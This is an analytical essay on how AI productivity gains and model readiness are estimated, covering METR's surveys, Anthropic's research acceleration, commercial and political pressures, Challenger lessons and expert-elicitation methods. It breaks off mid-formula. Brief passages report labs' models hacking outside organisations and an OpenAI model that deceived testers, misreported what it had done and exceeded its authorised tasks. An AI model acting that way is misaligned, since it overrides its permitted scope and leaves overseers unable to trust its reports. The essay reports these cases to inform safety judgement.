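Asking people about the value of their work instead of the hours it took avoids this problem but creates others. One of METR's questions asked how many months a person would have needed, without AI, to deliver work as valuable as last month's. Another asked how many copies of that person, all working without AI, their team would have to hire to replace them. Few workers have ever had reason to consider either question. A third question, about the fraction of their work's value, should have given roughly the same multiplier as the question about months, but the answers differed noticeably.

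Even consistent answers could all be wrong in the same way. The median survey respondent thought, in retrospect, that AI had made their work 1.3 times as valuable in March 2025. The developers in METR's first trial, which took place around that month, had expected AI to cut their time by 24 per cent, which would have made them about 1.3 times as fast. When timed, they were slower with AI. The two groups did different work, so this does not prove the survey's figure wrong, but agreement between two sets of self-reports is poor evidence that either is right.

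METR also examined the seven respondents who gave at least two value estimates of 10 times or more. It could inspect public work by two of them and was confident that both had overstated the gain. It thought another respondent's AI agents were doing an impressive amount of work, but that most of the gain was in quantity rather than value.

METR's own staff reported smaller gains in value than any other group. They knew about the 2025 trial, so they may have corrected their estimates towards the truth. They may instead have overcorrected, or AI may help less with their work, or they may have less room to switch to tasks that suit AI. METR leans weakly towards the first explanation. The survey can't show which explanation is right, because it recorded no outcomes to check the answers against.

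The sample may also be unrepresentative, because METR got replies from only about 2 per cent of the people it emailed, and those who finish a long questionnaire about AI may have unusual opinions of it. METR advises AI companies that run such surveys to ask about value and to put the questions to managers or productivity researchers, who may judge a team's gain with less bias than workers judge their own.

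### Twelve times the output, 1.9 times the progress

Anthropic employees' estimates of how much AI raised their productivity grew quickly during 2026. The Decoder reports that in March, the median estimate among 130 employees was that Mythos Preview had multiplied their output by 4. Anthropic thought the true figure was somewhat lower. By October, according to The Indian Express, staff using the company's most capable internal model estimated that they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, twice what they had reported a few months earlier with Mythos 5. The October and Mythos 5 figures came from informal Slack polls. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) gives 12 as the upper end of the answers, whereas The Indian Express gives it as the average.

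METR saw these polls during its eleven-week study of Anthropic, and compared the company's recent progress with its earlier progress. The main public measure was an index that combines a model's scores on many tests into one number. METR found that since October 2025 Anthropic's models had been improving on this index 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8.

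METR also judged more broadly that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks at about twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025. It said it would not be surprised if the true figure was closer to 1.3 or 3 times. thezvi calls this wider range a confidence interval, but METR did not attach a probability to it. The narrower interval expresses the statistical uncertainty in the index's trend, and the wider range also reflects METR's doubts about what the index leaves out.

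The figures of 12 and 1.9 differ in several ways unrelated to exaggeration, so the gap between them doesn't show that Anthropic's staff exaggerated sixfold.

The staff estimates and METR's figure use different baselines. Staff compared their current work with the same work done without AI, while METR compared Anthropic's current progress with its progress in a period when its researchers already had some help from AI. If that help had already made research 1.2 times as fast, 1.9 times the pace in that period would be about 2.3 times the pace without AI.

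One figure also describes a person and the other a company, and faster coding does not shorten the wait for experiments to finish. The effect of such waiting can be calculated. Let p be the share of the original working time that AI speeds up, and s the factor by which it speeds up that share. The rest takes as long as before, so the whole runs faster by:

Total speed-up = 1 ÷ ((1 − p) + p ÷ s)

Suppose that AI makes 55 per cent of the work 12 times faster and leaves the other 45 per cent unchanged. A project that used to take 100 days now takes 49.6 days, with 45 days for the unchanged part and about 4.6 for the rest. Staff who report that their part of the work runs 12 times faster are right, but the whole project runs only about 2.0 times faster.

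The 55 per cent is invented, but the formula can be used to calculate the share needed for any given total. For a total of 1.9, AI would have to make about 52 per cent of the work 12 times faster. The ends of METR's statistical interval, 1.5 and 2.8, would require about 36 and 70 per cent. None of these shares seems absurd for a company whose researchers write software but also wait for experiments. The formula is only a rough guide, since it assumes that tasks happen one after another and that finishing a project twice as fast doubles progress on the index.

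This calculation does not show that the staff were right, however, because the total barely depends on their estimate. If AI speeds up 55 per cent of the work:

| Speed-up of the part AI helps with | Speed-up of the whole project |
|---|---|
| 3 times | 1.6 times |
| 6 times | 1.8 times |
| 12 times | 2.0 times |
| Finished instantly | 2.2 times |

If staff reported a speedup of 12 when the true figure was 3, they would have overestimated it fourfold, but the project would still run 1.6 times faster, which is within METR's interval. The measured progress is therefore consistent with both accurate and badly mistaken staff estimates.

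Some of the gap is probably misjudgement. Infobae reports that METR regarded the polls as very weak evidence, partly because they took little effort to answer and partly because individual gains do not speed up the company by the same amount. A twelvefold gain means that someone does in a month what would otherwise take a year. Some people may do that on tasks that suit AI, but the answers may well include work that nobody would have done by hand, like the academic's website.

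Anthropic's code output offers another check. Its staff merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021 to 2024, though Anthropic thinks this almost certainly overstates the real gain in productivity. In a note for METR, Kwa (2026) applied several standard economic models to the figure, assuming that each line of code was as useful and concise as before. In all of them, coding agents alone had more than doubled a researcher's effective output. He stressed that this was his own opinion and that others at METR disagreed. His result depends heavily on the assumption about code quality, since AI can produce a lot of unnecessary code. But if he is roughly right, the staff had good reason to report a large gain, even if 12 was too high.

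The measurement also has weaknesses. The figure of 1.9 may be too high as a guide to progress in general, because the index favours tasks whose answers are easy to check, where AI may be improving fastest, or because Anthropic's earlier progress was unusually slow. But METR noted that the index had sometimes understated growth in real-world effects, and that some growth rates showed signs of having risen again recently.

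The result also depends on which models the researchers count. METR's figure is higher than the 1.7 in Anthropic's Haiku 5.5 system card because METR included newer models that Anthropic had not released.

METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration, and it estimated, with a great deal of uncertainty, that AI was responsible for about 80 per cent of the current acceleration. If that share applies here, AI accounts for about 0.7 of the 0.9 increase over the old pace, and Anthropic would have progressed about 1.2 times as fast as before without the extra help from AI.

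Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR said that much of this evidence could be interpreted in more than one way, and METR's own staff still disagreed with each other after seeing it. METR's estimate is better informed than a Slack poll, and METR does not gain from a reassuring answer as Anthropic might, but the estimate is still partly expert judgement.

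### When experts expect too little

Forecasts of the pace of AI progress have often been too low, so the overestimates in the 2025 trial and the Slack polls don't show that people close to AI always overestimate it.

The Forecasting Research Institute collects predictions from AI specialists and people with strong forecasting records. In *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research...* (2026), it said recent benchmark results suggested its median expert was substantially underestimating progress.

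Some people who study AI acceleration closely made the same mistake about Anthropic. thezvi writes that METR's team had not expected substantial acceleration, and that the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026. Greenblatt's whole range is below METR's statistical interval for the index, although 1.3 is also the lowest speed-up that METR said would not surprise it. He may also have been estimating a somewhat different measure.

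These low expectations were reasonable. Improvements in AI tend to become harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, so a company needs increasing effort just to maintain its pace. Progress also depends on computing power, which AI assistants cannot quickly create. METR said a marked acceleration would therefore be surprising, since it would probably require a remarkable increase in some other input. Most of the METR staff on the project came to believe in the acceleration only after seeing Anthropic's internal data.

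The same person can overestimate how much AI helps with today's task and underestimate how fast AI will improve over the next year. People make the first mistake when they imagine how long their own work would have taken without AI, and the second when they predict the combined effect of thousands of people, machines and experiments. The outside experts in the 2025 trial, who were economists and machine learning specialists, also overestimated how much AI helped, by even more than the developers did.

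Correcting staff estimates by a fixed ratio is risky. In the 2025 trial, the developers' estimate of how fast they were working was about 1.5 times too high. If a company divided the median of 4 from Anthropic's March survey by this ratio, the result would be about 2.7. The correction alone would move the estimate below the threefold speed-up that Anthropic had used as its threshold for Opus 4.5, and it would be based on sixteen programmers using tools that were already a year old.

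## How commercial and political pressure changes the answers

The programmers in METR's 2025 trial had little to gain from giving one answer over another, while people who judge readiness at an AI company often have a great deal to gain. A correction based on disinterested people's answers will not remove a bias that changes with the question and with who will read the answer.

### Which way each pressure pushes

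A company that finds its model over a danger threshold may have to delay a release or pay for stronger safeguards, which gives it a reason to underestimate the danger. This matters most when the honest estimate is just above the threshold. Someone who thought Anthropic's research was running at 2.1 times its old pace would have to lower that estimate by only about 5 per cent to reach the threshold of 2, while someone who thought it was running at 4 times the old pace would have to halve theirs.

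Customers and investors pay for usefulness, so they push developers the other way, toward saying their systems are ready. Karpf (2026) notes in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Anthropic was talking of a $30 trillion market while preparing to go public. Sales on that scale would require AI to do much of the world's paid work reliably.

Anthropic's stock market listing increased the financial pressure on its leaders. Dario Amodei, the chief executive, and six co-founders together own about 10 per cent of the company, a stake worth nearly $150 billion at the offer price, according to The Korea Times' *Anthropic tops SpaceX with record $2 trillion Nasdaq debut* (2026). Anthropic has also made nearly $900 billion of computing commitments, which will be harder to meet if a delay reduces sales. Many employees hold shares too, but one person's survey answer barely affects the share price, and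 a junior researcher probably worries more about annoying her manager. The financial motive is stronger for a founder who can delay a launch.

Rivals add to the pressure. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Amodei wrote that commercial incentives could spur a "race to the bottom" and make AI's risks more acute. But in a reply that thezvi reproduces, he told a critic that a company can raise the whole industry's safety standards far more effectively if it is at the frontier. This may be true, but believing it makes competitive pressure harder to recognise, because someone who thinks falling behind would itself be dangerous can feel she is being responsible when she resists a delay.

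Some pressures favour higher estimates of danger. A researcher who joined a company to prevent a catastrophe may believe the chance of one is 10 per cent but report 30, because she thinks a false alarm would do much less harm than a missed warning. If the board then also allows for how bad a catastrophe would be, it counts the same caution twice.

A company can also profit from sounding worried. Customers who hear a warning that a model is dangerously capable also learn that it is capable, and Karpf points out that Anthropic was winning the AI race when Amodei asked everyone to slow down. A reputation for care also attracts recruits. Amodei says that when people accept a job at Anthropic because of some responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and that those companies then become more interested in the practice. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*,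 thezvi worries that candidates may name such a practice because they think Anthropic wants to hear it.

Securities law gives a company another reason to disclose danger, since a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk. This may be partly why Anthropic first declared in its prospectus that its research-acceleration threshold had been met, though no public evidence shows this.

Some biases don't come from threats or rewards. Employees betting in companies' internal prediction markets have tended to be too optimistic, even though they stood to gain from being accurate.

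### From 1 in 100 to 1 in 100,000

The best-known case of engineers and managers giving different estimates of the same risk comes from NASA. The space shuttle Challenger broke apart shortly after launch on 28 January 1986, killing all seven people on board. The physicist Richard Feynman served on the Rogers Commission, which investigated the accident. His appendix to its report, *Personal Observations on the Reliability of the Shuttle*, found that estimates of the chance of losing a shuttle on any one flight ranged from about 1 in 100 to 1 in 100,000. Working engineers gave the higher estimates of risk, and management gave the lowest.

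Feynman pointed out that if management's figure of 1 in 100,000 were right, NASA could launch a shuttle every day for 300 years and expect to lose only one. NASA lost two shuttles in 135 flights, Challenger and then Columbia in 2003. The chance of losing at least two would have been about 39 per cent if the risk on each flight had been 1 in 100, but less than one in a million if it had been 1 in 100,000. NASA changed the shuttle after Challenger, so the risk was not constant and this check is rough, but no plausible adjustment would make management's figure credible.

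Engineers also disagreed with each other about how likely the main engines were to fail. NASA's own engineers put the chance at about 1 in 300, while engineers at Rocketdyne, the company that built the engines, said 1 in 10,000. An independent consultant thought 1 or 2 in 100 was reasonable. Rocketdyne's engineers had technical knowledge and a product to defend, and they gave the lowest of the three estimates.

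Management reasoned that because the shuttle carried people, the probability of success was "necessarily very close to 1.0". Feynman asked whether this meant that the probability was close to 1 or that it ought to be. An AI company could make the same mistake by reasoning that a model it has released must be low-risk because its policy allows only low-risk releases.

An estimate can also shrink without anyone telling a large lie. If an engineer's figure of 1 in 100 passes through five layers of managers and each divides it by four, it ends up at about 1 in 100,000. Each manager could regard the change as a reasonable allowance for an engineer's excessive caution. Feynman did not show that NASA's figure arose this way.

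The evening before the launch, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the shuttle's booster rockets, advised NASA not to launch below 53°F (12°C), because cold might stop the rubber O-rings from sealing the rockets' joints. NASA managers challenged the advice. Thiokol's managers then talked privately, and one told the company's head of engineering to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Thiokol withdrew its objection, and the officials who made the final decision to launch never learned of it.

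Roger Boisjoly, one of the engineers, told the commission that he and his colleagues had been expected to prove that the launch was unsafe, when they normally had to prove that it was safe. When the evidence is inconclusive, the burden of proof decides the outcome. A company that releases models unless staff can show they are dangerous will release many that it would have held back if staff had to show they were safe, even if everyone's estimates are the same.

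### When a warning sign becomes normal

The sociologist Diane Vaughan expected to find misconduct when she began studying the Challenger disaster, but she changed her mind after reading the records. In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996) she describes what she calls the normalisation of deviance. Engineers first found damage to an O-ring after the shuttle's second flight, in 1981. The design did not allow for any damage, so they investigated, found an explanation and judged the risk acceptable. The shuttle flew again and returned safely. When they later found more damage, they compared it with what they had already accepted instead of with the original design, so a slightly worse result seemed like a small step.

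Feynman gives the example of a flight on which hot gas eroded an O-ring to a third of the depth at which a ring had failed in a test. NASA called this a safety factor of three. But the ring was not supposed to erode at all, so the damage showed that engineers did not fully understand the joint.

Successful flights were weak evidence that the damage was harmless. A shuttle with a 1 in 100 chance of disaster on each flight would survive 24 flights about 79 per cent of the time. The 24 successes before Challenger therefore did little to show whether the engineers' estimate or management's was right, though they must have felt reassuring.

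In Vaughan's account, people reported the damage through the proper channels and believed what they said about it, so anonymity would not have changed their answers. They needed someone to check the evidence again against the original standard.

Her account explains the years before the launch better than the final evening, when several engineers objected openly and their managers overruled them. But by then Thiokol had defended the O-rings as an acceptable risk for years, so its engineers had to argue against their own company's earlier analyses, using patchy temperature data.

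Between July and September 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google each disclosed that a model had hacked outside organisations, according to KTVU. Meta blamed a "misconfiguration" during testing. According to a list of criticisms that thezvi reproduces, Anthropic told Congress that its incidents were "best understood as a consequence of the misconfiguration" rather than as evidence of misaligned goals, then walked the letter back. Amodei accepted that the company could have handled this better.

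Misconfiguration may explain how each model reached the internet, but it doesn't explain why the models attacked real organisations once they got there. A company that closes each case when it finds the faulty setting may never investigate that behaviour.

### A judgement the Department of War did not want

In early 2026, Anthropic gave the American government an unwelcome answer about what its models were ready to do. The company had a $200 million contract with the Department of War, the Trump administration's name for the Department of Defense, and was the first frontier AI company to put its models on classified government networks. It prohibited the use of Claude for mass surveillance of Americans and for fully autonomous weapons, according to National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*.

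Only the ban on autonomous weapons rested on a readiness judgement. According to PJ Media's *Claude’s Ethical Limits Just Lost to Pentagon Procurement Law* (2026), Anthropic argued that current frontier models are not reliable enough to select and engage targets without human involvement. Better models could in principle change that judgement. Anthropic's objection to surveillance was about privacy, and would stand even if Claude worked perfectly.

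The department wanted to make these decisions itself. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) recounts the dispute from a court opinion. In January, War Secretary Pete Hegseth told the department to put "any lawful use" language into its AI contracts. On 24 February he demanded that Amodei accept such a term within three days. Anthropic refused on the 26th. The next day, President Trump and Hegseth announced on social media that they intended to remove the company from the federal supply chain. On 3 March, Hegseth formally declared Claude a "significant supply chain risk". His department then ordered Anthropic's products removed within 180 days and barred contractors from using them in department work.

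The department explained its decision by saying that officials could not be sure Claude would perform a lawful task when they needed it. They doubted this because Claude had refused some requests from government users, and because the department and Anthropic had disagreed about whether the contract allowed its use in an overseas operation. Anthropic feared a different failure, that a model might attack the wrong target. Both fears could be justified for the same model, and testers could measure the two failure rates separately.

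The two sides also disagreed about who should have the final say. Emil Michael, a senior Pentagon official, wrote that no private company would "insert their opinions in the chain of command", according to MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation*. Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that OpenAI's contracts with the Pentagon also forbid using its technology to direct autonomous weapons, so such a ban does not by itself explain why the Pentagon excluded Anthropic.

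Two courts have reached different results under different laws, and neither result depended on whether Claude could safely choose targets. On 27 August, Judge Rita Lin in California set aside one designation, made under a law that applies only if an adversary engages in sabotage or subversion. She found that officials had wanted "to make a public example out of Anthropic" for criticising the government, as quoted in Formosa Deportiva's *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*. On 25 September, an appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one, under a law that covers "any person" who might "manipulate" how a product works. The majority held that training Claude to refuse tasks counted as manipulation, whatever Anthropic's motive. It found that the department had excluded the company for refusing a contract term, not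 for its views on AI safety.

In October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. Seventeen former national security officials supported Anthropic, arguing that the department had decided first and supplied reasons afterwards (MeriTalk, *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*). On 18 November, the government opposed a rehearing (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). The court had not decided by 20 November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thought the court would probably agree to rehear the case, because it had reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018.

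Anthropic did not change its answer under this pressure, but other companies may learn from what happened to it. Judge Karen Henderson, who dissented, wrote that a contractor would now have to accept the secretary's demands or risk being designated a national security threat. A company that doubts its model is ready for some military use has a new reason to keep quiet, much as intelligence analysts may soften a finding that their government doesn't want. No public evidence yet shows that any AI company has hidden or softened its doubts for this reason, but outsiders would find this hard to detect.

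Opponents can also use a company's frank statements about danger against it. *'America First' Think Tank Backs Pentagon In Anthropic Fight* (Foretek, 2026) reports that a think tank aligned with Trump urged the court not to rehear the case and cited Anthropic's own statements about the threats frontier models pose.

The White House has also publicly opposed slowing AI. The Associated Press reported in September that Trump had vowed never to "stifle" it, while leading executives were urging caution. Scripps News reports that his administration has encouraged AI companies to police themselves on safety. The companies therefore decide for themselves whether their models are too dangerous to release, and the government has made clear that it would prefer them to go ahead.

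### When a company holds a model back

Developers sometimes hold back a model despite pressure to release it. OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra instead of releasing it in October 2026, although it had planned to put the model into ChatGPT and its coding product, Codex. The news came a day before its annual developer conference.

*OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that, in internal tests, the model was more deceptive than its predecessor and sometimes did not accurately disclose what it had done. It also went beyond its authorised tasks without checking first. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that it "didn't quite meet the bar" on these points. But the model was less likely than its predecessor to give up when a task became difficult. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* describes this as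 a trade-off between making a model persistent and keeping it within its limits.

OpenAI's decision to hold the model back shows that companies do not always give in to pressure. How much more it shows depends on how much OpenAI lost by it and on what a less careful company would have done. OpenAI also had a commercial reason to hold the model back, because customers don't want an agent that misreports its own work. It was already under scrutiny for the attack on Hugging Face, an AI developer platform, and for another model's access to an Australian health database, so one more incident could have been very expensive. It could also keep selling the earlier GPT-6 Astra.

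A company's decision is weak evidence of its principles if its commercial interests would have led it to do the same thing. Bayes' rule shows this with some invented figures. Suppose a reader thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that OpenAI keeps to its safety standards when doing so is costly, and that a company which does so would shelve a model like this 90 per cent of the time. If a company that puts sales first would shelve it only 5 per cent of the time, the reader's probability should rise to about 95 per cent. If such a company would shelve it 60 per cent of the time, because the model is also a poor product, the probability should rise only to 60 per cent.

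Outsiders also can't tell from one shelved model how often pressure leads companies to release models despite serious doubts among their staff, because they may never hear about those doubts. The Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'* calls the shelving a rare case. It could be rare because few models fall short or because companies usually release the ones that do.

It can be hard to establish what a company gives up when it makes a decision. On the day Anthropic listed its shares, Amodei promised that it would "not bend to either business or political pressure", according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*. Eleven days later he announced that Anthropic had delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, to January. Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* reports that he said no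 incident had prompted the delay and that the company was moving more than 100 additional employees to safety work. Six weeks is a substantial delay when leading American companies are often only a few months apart.

Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* replies that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original schedule or can check when training starts. Anthropic had also listed a delay of more than a month among the business risks it described to investors in October. Its shares rose by about 7 per cent on the morning the delay became news, but index funds had to buy the stock that day, so the rise is weak evidence of how investors judged the delay.

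Anthropic probably gave up more by holding back its Mythos models. Amodei says the company had them in February, did not make them generally available until June, and likely lost a significant part of a lead of several months. His critic Nathan Calvin lists decisions that point the other way, including Anthropic's decision to drop its commitment to slow or stop on its own if it could not provide enough assurance about risk. A list of sacrifices is better evidence than a single one, but each side chose its own examples.

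Even a very expensive decision mainly shows that a company was sincere, not that its estimate was accurate. OpenAI would have lost just as much by shelving GPT-6.1 Astra if its tests had raised a false alarm. Since the public never used the model, nobody will learn how it would have behaved.

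## Structured methods for questioning experts

Even a sincere company can learn little from its staff if it asks them a vague question. Vague questions are easier to fix than commercial pressure. A good question specifies an event that someone can later check, a date, and the access and tools the model will have, and it asks for a number.

### What "serious possibility" meant

In March 1951, American intelligence analysts wrote that an attack on Yugoslavia by the Soviet Union's allies that year should be considered a "serious possibility". Sherman Kent, one of the officials responsible, recalled in *Words of Estimative Probability* (1964) that a State Department official asked him what odds he had in mind. Kent said about 65 to 35 in favour of an attack, which alarmed the official, who had assumed the odds were much lower. Kent then asked the members of the board that had approved the wording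 what odds they had meant, and their answers ranged from about 20 per cent to about 80 per cent.

American intelligence agencies now have a standard meaning for such words. Intelligence Community Directive 203, in its 2015 version, ties them to ranges:

| Words | Probability |
|---|---|
| Almost no chance, remote | 1–5% |
| Very unlikely, highly improbable | 5–20% |
| Unlikely, improbable | 20–45% |
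| Roughly even chance | 45–55% |
| Likely, probable | 55–80% |
| Very likely, highly probable | 80–95% |
| Almost certain, nearly certain | 95–99% |

The directive also tells analysts not to put a likelihood and a level of confidence in the same sentence. "Likely" describes how probable the event is, while "high confidence" describes the evidence and reasoning behind the judgement. A developer might estimate a 30 per cent chance that its model has crossed a threshold on the basis of excellent evidence or almost none.

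A standard scale helps only if readers use it. The psychologist David Budescu and colleagues tested a similar scale used by the United Nations' climate panel. Readers tended to interpret its terms as closer to 50 per cent than the panel intended, even with the scale in front of them. Their interpretations were more accurate when the numbers appeared beside the words in the sentence.

The ranges are also too wide for some decisions about AI. A 1 per cent and a 5 per cent chance of a disaster are both "remote", but a board might accept only the first. Anthropic's survey about Opus 4.6 was even coarser, because its lowest answer covered the first three rows of the table and half of the fourth.

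Numerical estimates don't help much if experts have different events in mind. Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, asked 272 AI experts about 24 kinds of risk. The experts gave 18 of them at least a 10 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe within five years if organisations carried on as usual. But a catastrophe could mean more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or civilisation-scale damage to something intangible such as democracy. One expert thinking of a financial loss and another thinking of a pandemic could both answer 15 per cent while estimating the chances of different events. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that these definitions may not be equally severe, and say their figures summarise what experts believe rather than calibrated frequencies.

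### Rewriting a vague question

Suppose a company wants to ask its staff, "Is the model close to being able to do a junior researcher's job?" People may disagree about what "close" means, which parts of the job count, and whether the model gets help. A better version would be:

> On 1 March 2027, three reviewers from outside the model's team will draw 20 tasks at random from those that newly hired researchers completed in February. The model will attempt each task alone, with a command line, internet access, the company's code and up to 48 hours. How many of the 20 results will at least two reviewers accept without changes?

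In *A Practical Guide to Structured Expert Elicitation using the IDEA Protocol*, Hemming, Burgman and colleagues advise that questions specify the time, place, units and method of measurement. They also recommend asking for frequencies, such as "how many out of 20", rather than percentages, which people are more likely to misunderstand.

The new question is narrower than the old one. A model might complete 18 of the 20 tasks and still be unable to decide which tasks are worth doing. The company should therefore state before the test what result would count as replacing a junior researcher, and why. Otherwise, it can choose a standard afterwards that gives the answer it wants.

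Even carefully written questions can fail. Hemming, Walshe and colleagues (2018), in *Eliciting improved quantitative judgements using the IDEA protocol*, recruited 76 people to answer 14 questions about future conditions on Australia's Great Barrier Reef. The agencies that collect the data had reviewed the questions for clarity, but two were still ambiguous. Nobody could check the answers to another question, about stranded turtles, because the method of recording strandings changed during the study. An AI company could have the same problem if it updated its testing software between the forecast and the result.

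### The IDEA protocol, step by step

The reef study used the IDEA method ("investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate"). Researchers developed it after the Australian government asked for help with biosecurity decisions. They later tested the whole protocol in a forecasting tournament that an American intelligence research agency began in 2011.

A facilitator first recruits a varied group and explains the questions. Each person then investigates alone and privately answers four questions about each quantity. For the 20 research tasks, these would be:

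1. Realistically, what is the lowest plausible number that the reviewers will accept?
2. Realistically, what is the highest plausible number?
3. What is your best estimate?
4. How confident are you, from 50 to 100 per cent, that the true number will be between your lowest and highest?

The questions ask for the extremes first because people who start with a best estimate tend to stay too close to it. This order makes them think about how the result could be surprisingly low or high. The words "realistically" and "plausible" discourage useless answers such as "between 0 and 20". The confidence scale starts at 50 per cent because a lower figure would mean that the expert thinks the truth is probably outside their own range, which people rarely believe.

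People choose their own confidence levels, so the facilitator has to put their ranges on a common scale before comparing them. The reef study used 80 per cent:

New lower limit = best − (best − lowest) × 80 ÷ confidence

New upper limit = best + (highest − best) × 80 ÷ confidence

Suppose a researcher's lowest, highest and best answers are 5, 14 and 8, and she is 60 per cent confident in that range. Rescaling it to 80 per cent confidence gives a lower limit of 8 − 3 × 80 ÷ 60 = 4 and an upper limit of 8 + 6 × 80 ÷ 60 = 16. This is an approximation, so she can change the range if it doesn't match what she believes.

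The group then sees everyone's estimates without names and discusses them, with no requirement to agree. The facilitator asks the people with the highest and lowest estimates to explain their reasoning, and the group shares evidence and clears up different readings of the question. Hemming and colleagues advise facilitators to keep background data back until this stage, because people may anchor on a number they have just seen.

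Finally, each person privately gives a second set of answers, and the facilitator averages the best estimates, lower limits and upper limits separately.

A different format suits an event that either happens or doesn't, such as a model crossing a threshold by a certain date. The facilitator asks experts for the lowest plausible probability, the highest and their best estimate, but not how confident they are in the range, because few people can meaningfully estimate how likely a probability is to be right.

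Hemming and colleagues allow two weeks to four months to prepare an elicitation and another two to six weeks to collect the answers. For face-to-face work, they recommend no more than 15 to 20 questions a day. A developer that started from scratch for each model might finish after it had trained the next one. It could avoid this by keeping a panel and a set of tested questions ready.

The practical guide allows one person to fill several organising roles, including facilitator and analyst, if there is no conflict of interest. At an AI company, the manager who wants to launch the model has such a conflict and should not run the discussion.

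### Does it reduce overconfidence?

The best direct evidence concerns the four-part question. Andrew Speirs-Bridge and colleagues (2010) tested it on epidemiologists and ecologists in three small studies. After the researchers converted the answers to 80 per cent ranges, about 68 per cent of the ranges contained the true value. The experts were still overconfident, but less so than experts in earlier research. Two of the studies compared the four-part question with a format in which the researchers set the confidence level. The four-part question did better, though the size of the advantage was very uncertain.

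In the reef study, the group averages almost always beat individuals, and the discussion improved them further. Some of the gain came from catching simple mistakes. One question asked how many crown-of-thorns starfish divers would see on average in a two-minute tow behind a boat. One participant answered 60, said during the discussion that this was wrong, and changed it to 0.6 after analysing the data. Another, who had misplaced the reef on the map, lowered their best guess to 4. The true figure was 0.14, so both revised answers were still too high, but the first participant's original answer was more than 400 times too high.

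It is hard to get the same benefit by finding the best expert and asking only them. Hemming and colleagues cite research from many fields in which years of experience and peer recommendations did not predict good judgement under uncertainty. When they asked participants to nominate experts, 85 of the nominations were for men and 37 for women. *Predicting and reasoning about replicability using structured groups* also cites evidence that more confident individuals are no more accurate on average.

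IDEA has also performed well against prediction markets in early studies, according to *Bioengineering horizon scan 2020*. But averaging people's estimates only cancels errors that differ from person to person. If everyone at a company overestimates how much time AI saves, as nearly all groups did in METR's 2025 trial, the average will be too high. Discussion may not help unless someone in the group has different evidence, which is a reason to include people from outside the company.

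### Delphi and the Sheffield framework

IDEA is a modified form of Delphi, which researchers at the RAND Corporation developed in the 1950s. In a typical Delphi study, experts answer a questionnaire anonymously, read a summary of the group's answers and reasons, and then revise their own. They may do this several times without meeting. Saeri and colleagues used three rounds. Anonymity makes it harder for senior people to dominate, but experts who communicate only through summaries have less chance to question one another. IDEA adds a discussion, and *Bioengineering horizon scan 2020* cites research in which sharing information this way made Delphi-style forecasts more accurate. Unlike many Delphi studies, IDEA does not aim for consensus.

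The Sheffield Elicitation Framework (SHELF), developed by the statisticians Tony O'Hagan and Jeremy Oakley, seeks a single agreed answer. Experts meet in a workshop and first write down their own judgements. They might give a median and quartiles, which together divide the probability into four equal parts, or place counters in columns to show how likely they think each range of values is. The facilitator fits a curve to each person's answers, and the group discusses the differences. The experts then agree on one curve that represents what a rational, impartial observer would believe after hearing the discussion.

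This produces a full probability distribution, while IDEA's standard questions give only a best estimate and a range. A group can also use reasoning that a formula would leave out. If one chemist has seen a decisive experiment, the others can adopt her view, whereas a simple average of ten people would give it only a tenth of the weight. *Mathematically aggregating experts' predictions of possible futures* calls combining judgements through group discussion behavioural aggregation, and combining them with a formula mathematical aggregation.

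SHELF's drawback is that requiring agreement gives influence to whoever is hardest to contradict. A junior researcher in a workshop would have to disagree with senior colleagues in person and then endorse the group's result. The facilitator can reduce this problem, but the final curve won't show how far she moved from her own view. IDEA keeps each person's second answer, so a company using it could report that two of its twelve experts still put the risk above 20 per cent. Few published studies compare SHELF's agreed curves with known answers, so there is also less evidence on whether it reduces overconfidence.

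### Cooke's classical model

The basic form of IDEA weights all experts equally. Roger Cooke, a mathematician then at Delft University of Technology, proposed weighting experts by how well they do on a test. In his classical model, described in *Experts in Uncertainty* (1991), experts answer the questions the organisers care about along with seed questions, whose answers the organisers already know or will soon learn.

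For each question, an expert gives three numbers. She thinks there is a 5 per cent chance that the truth is below the first, a 50 per cent chance that it is below the second and a 95 per cent chance that it is below the third. These numbers create four ranges. If she is well calibrated, about 5 per cent of the true values will fall in the lowest range, 45 per cent in each of the middle two and 5 per cent in the highest.

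Suppose two experts each answer ten seed questions:

| Range | Expected out of 10 | Expert A | Expert B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below the 5% point | 0.5 | 2 | 0 |
| 5% to 50% | 4.5 | 3 | 5 |
| 50% to 95% | 4.5 | 3 | 5 |
| Above the 95% point | 0.5 | 2 | 0 |

Four of the ten true values fell outside A's ranges, when only one should have, so she looks overconfident. None fell outside B's, so his ranges may be slightly too wide.

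Cooke measures the gap between the observed shares, s, and the expected shares, p:

D = Σ s × ln(s ÷ p)

The sum runs over the four ranges, and an empty range contributes zero. For A:

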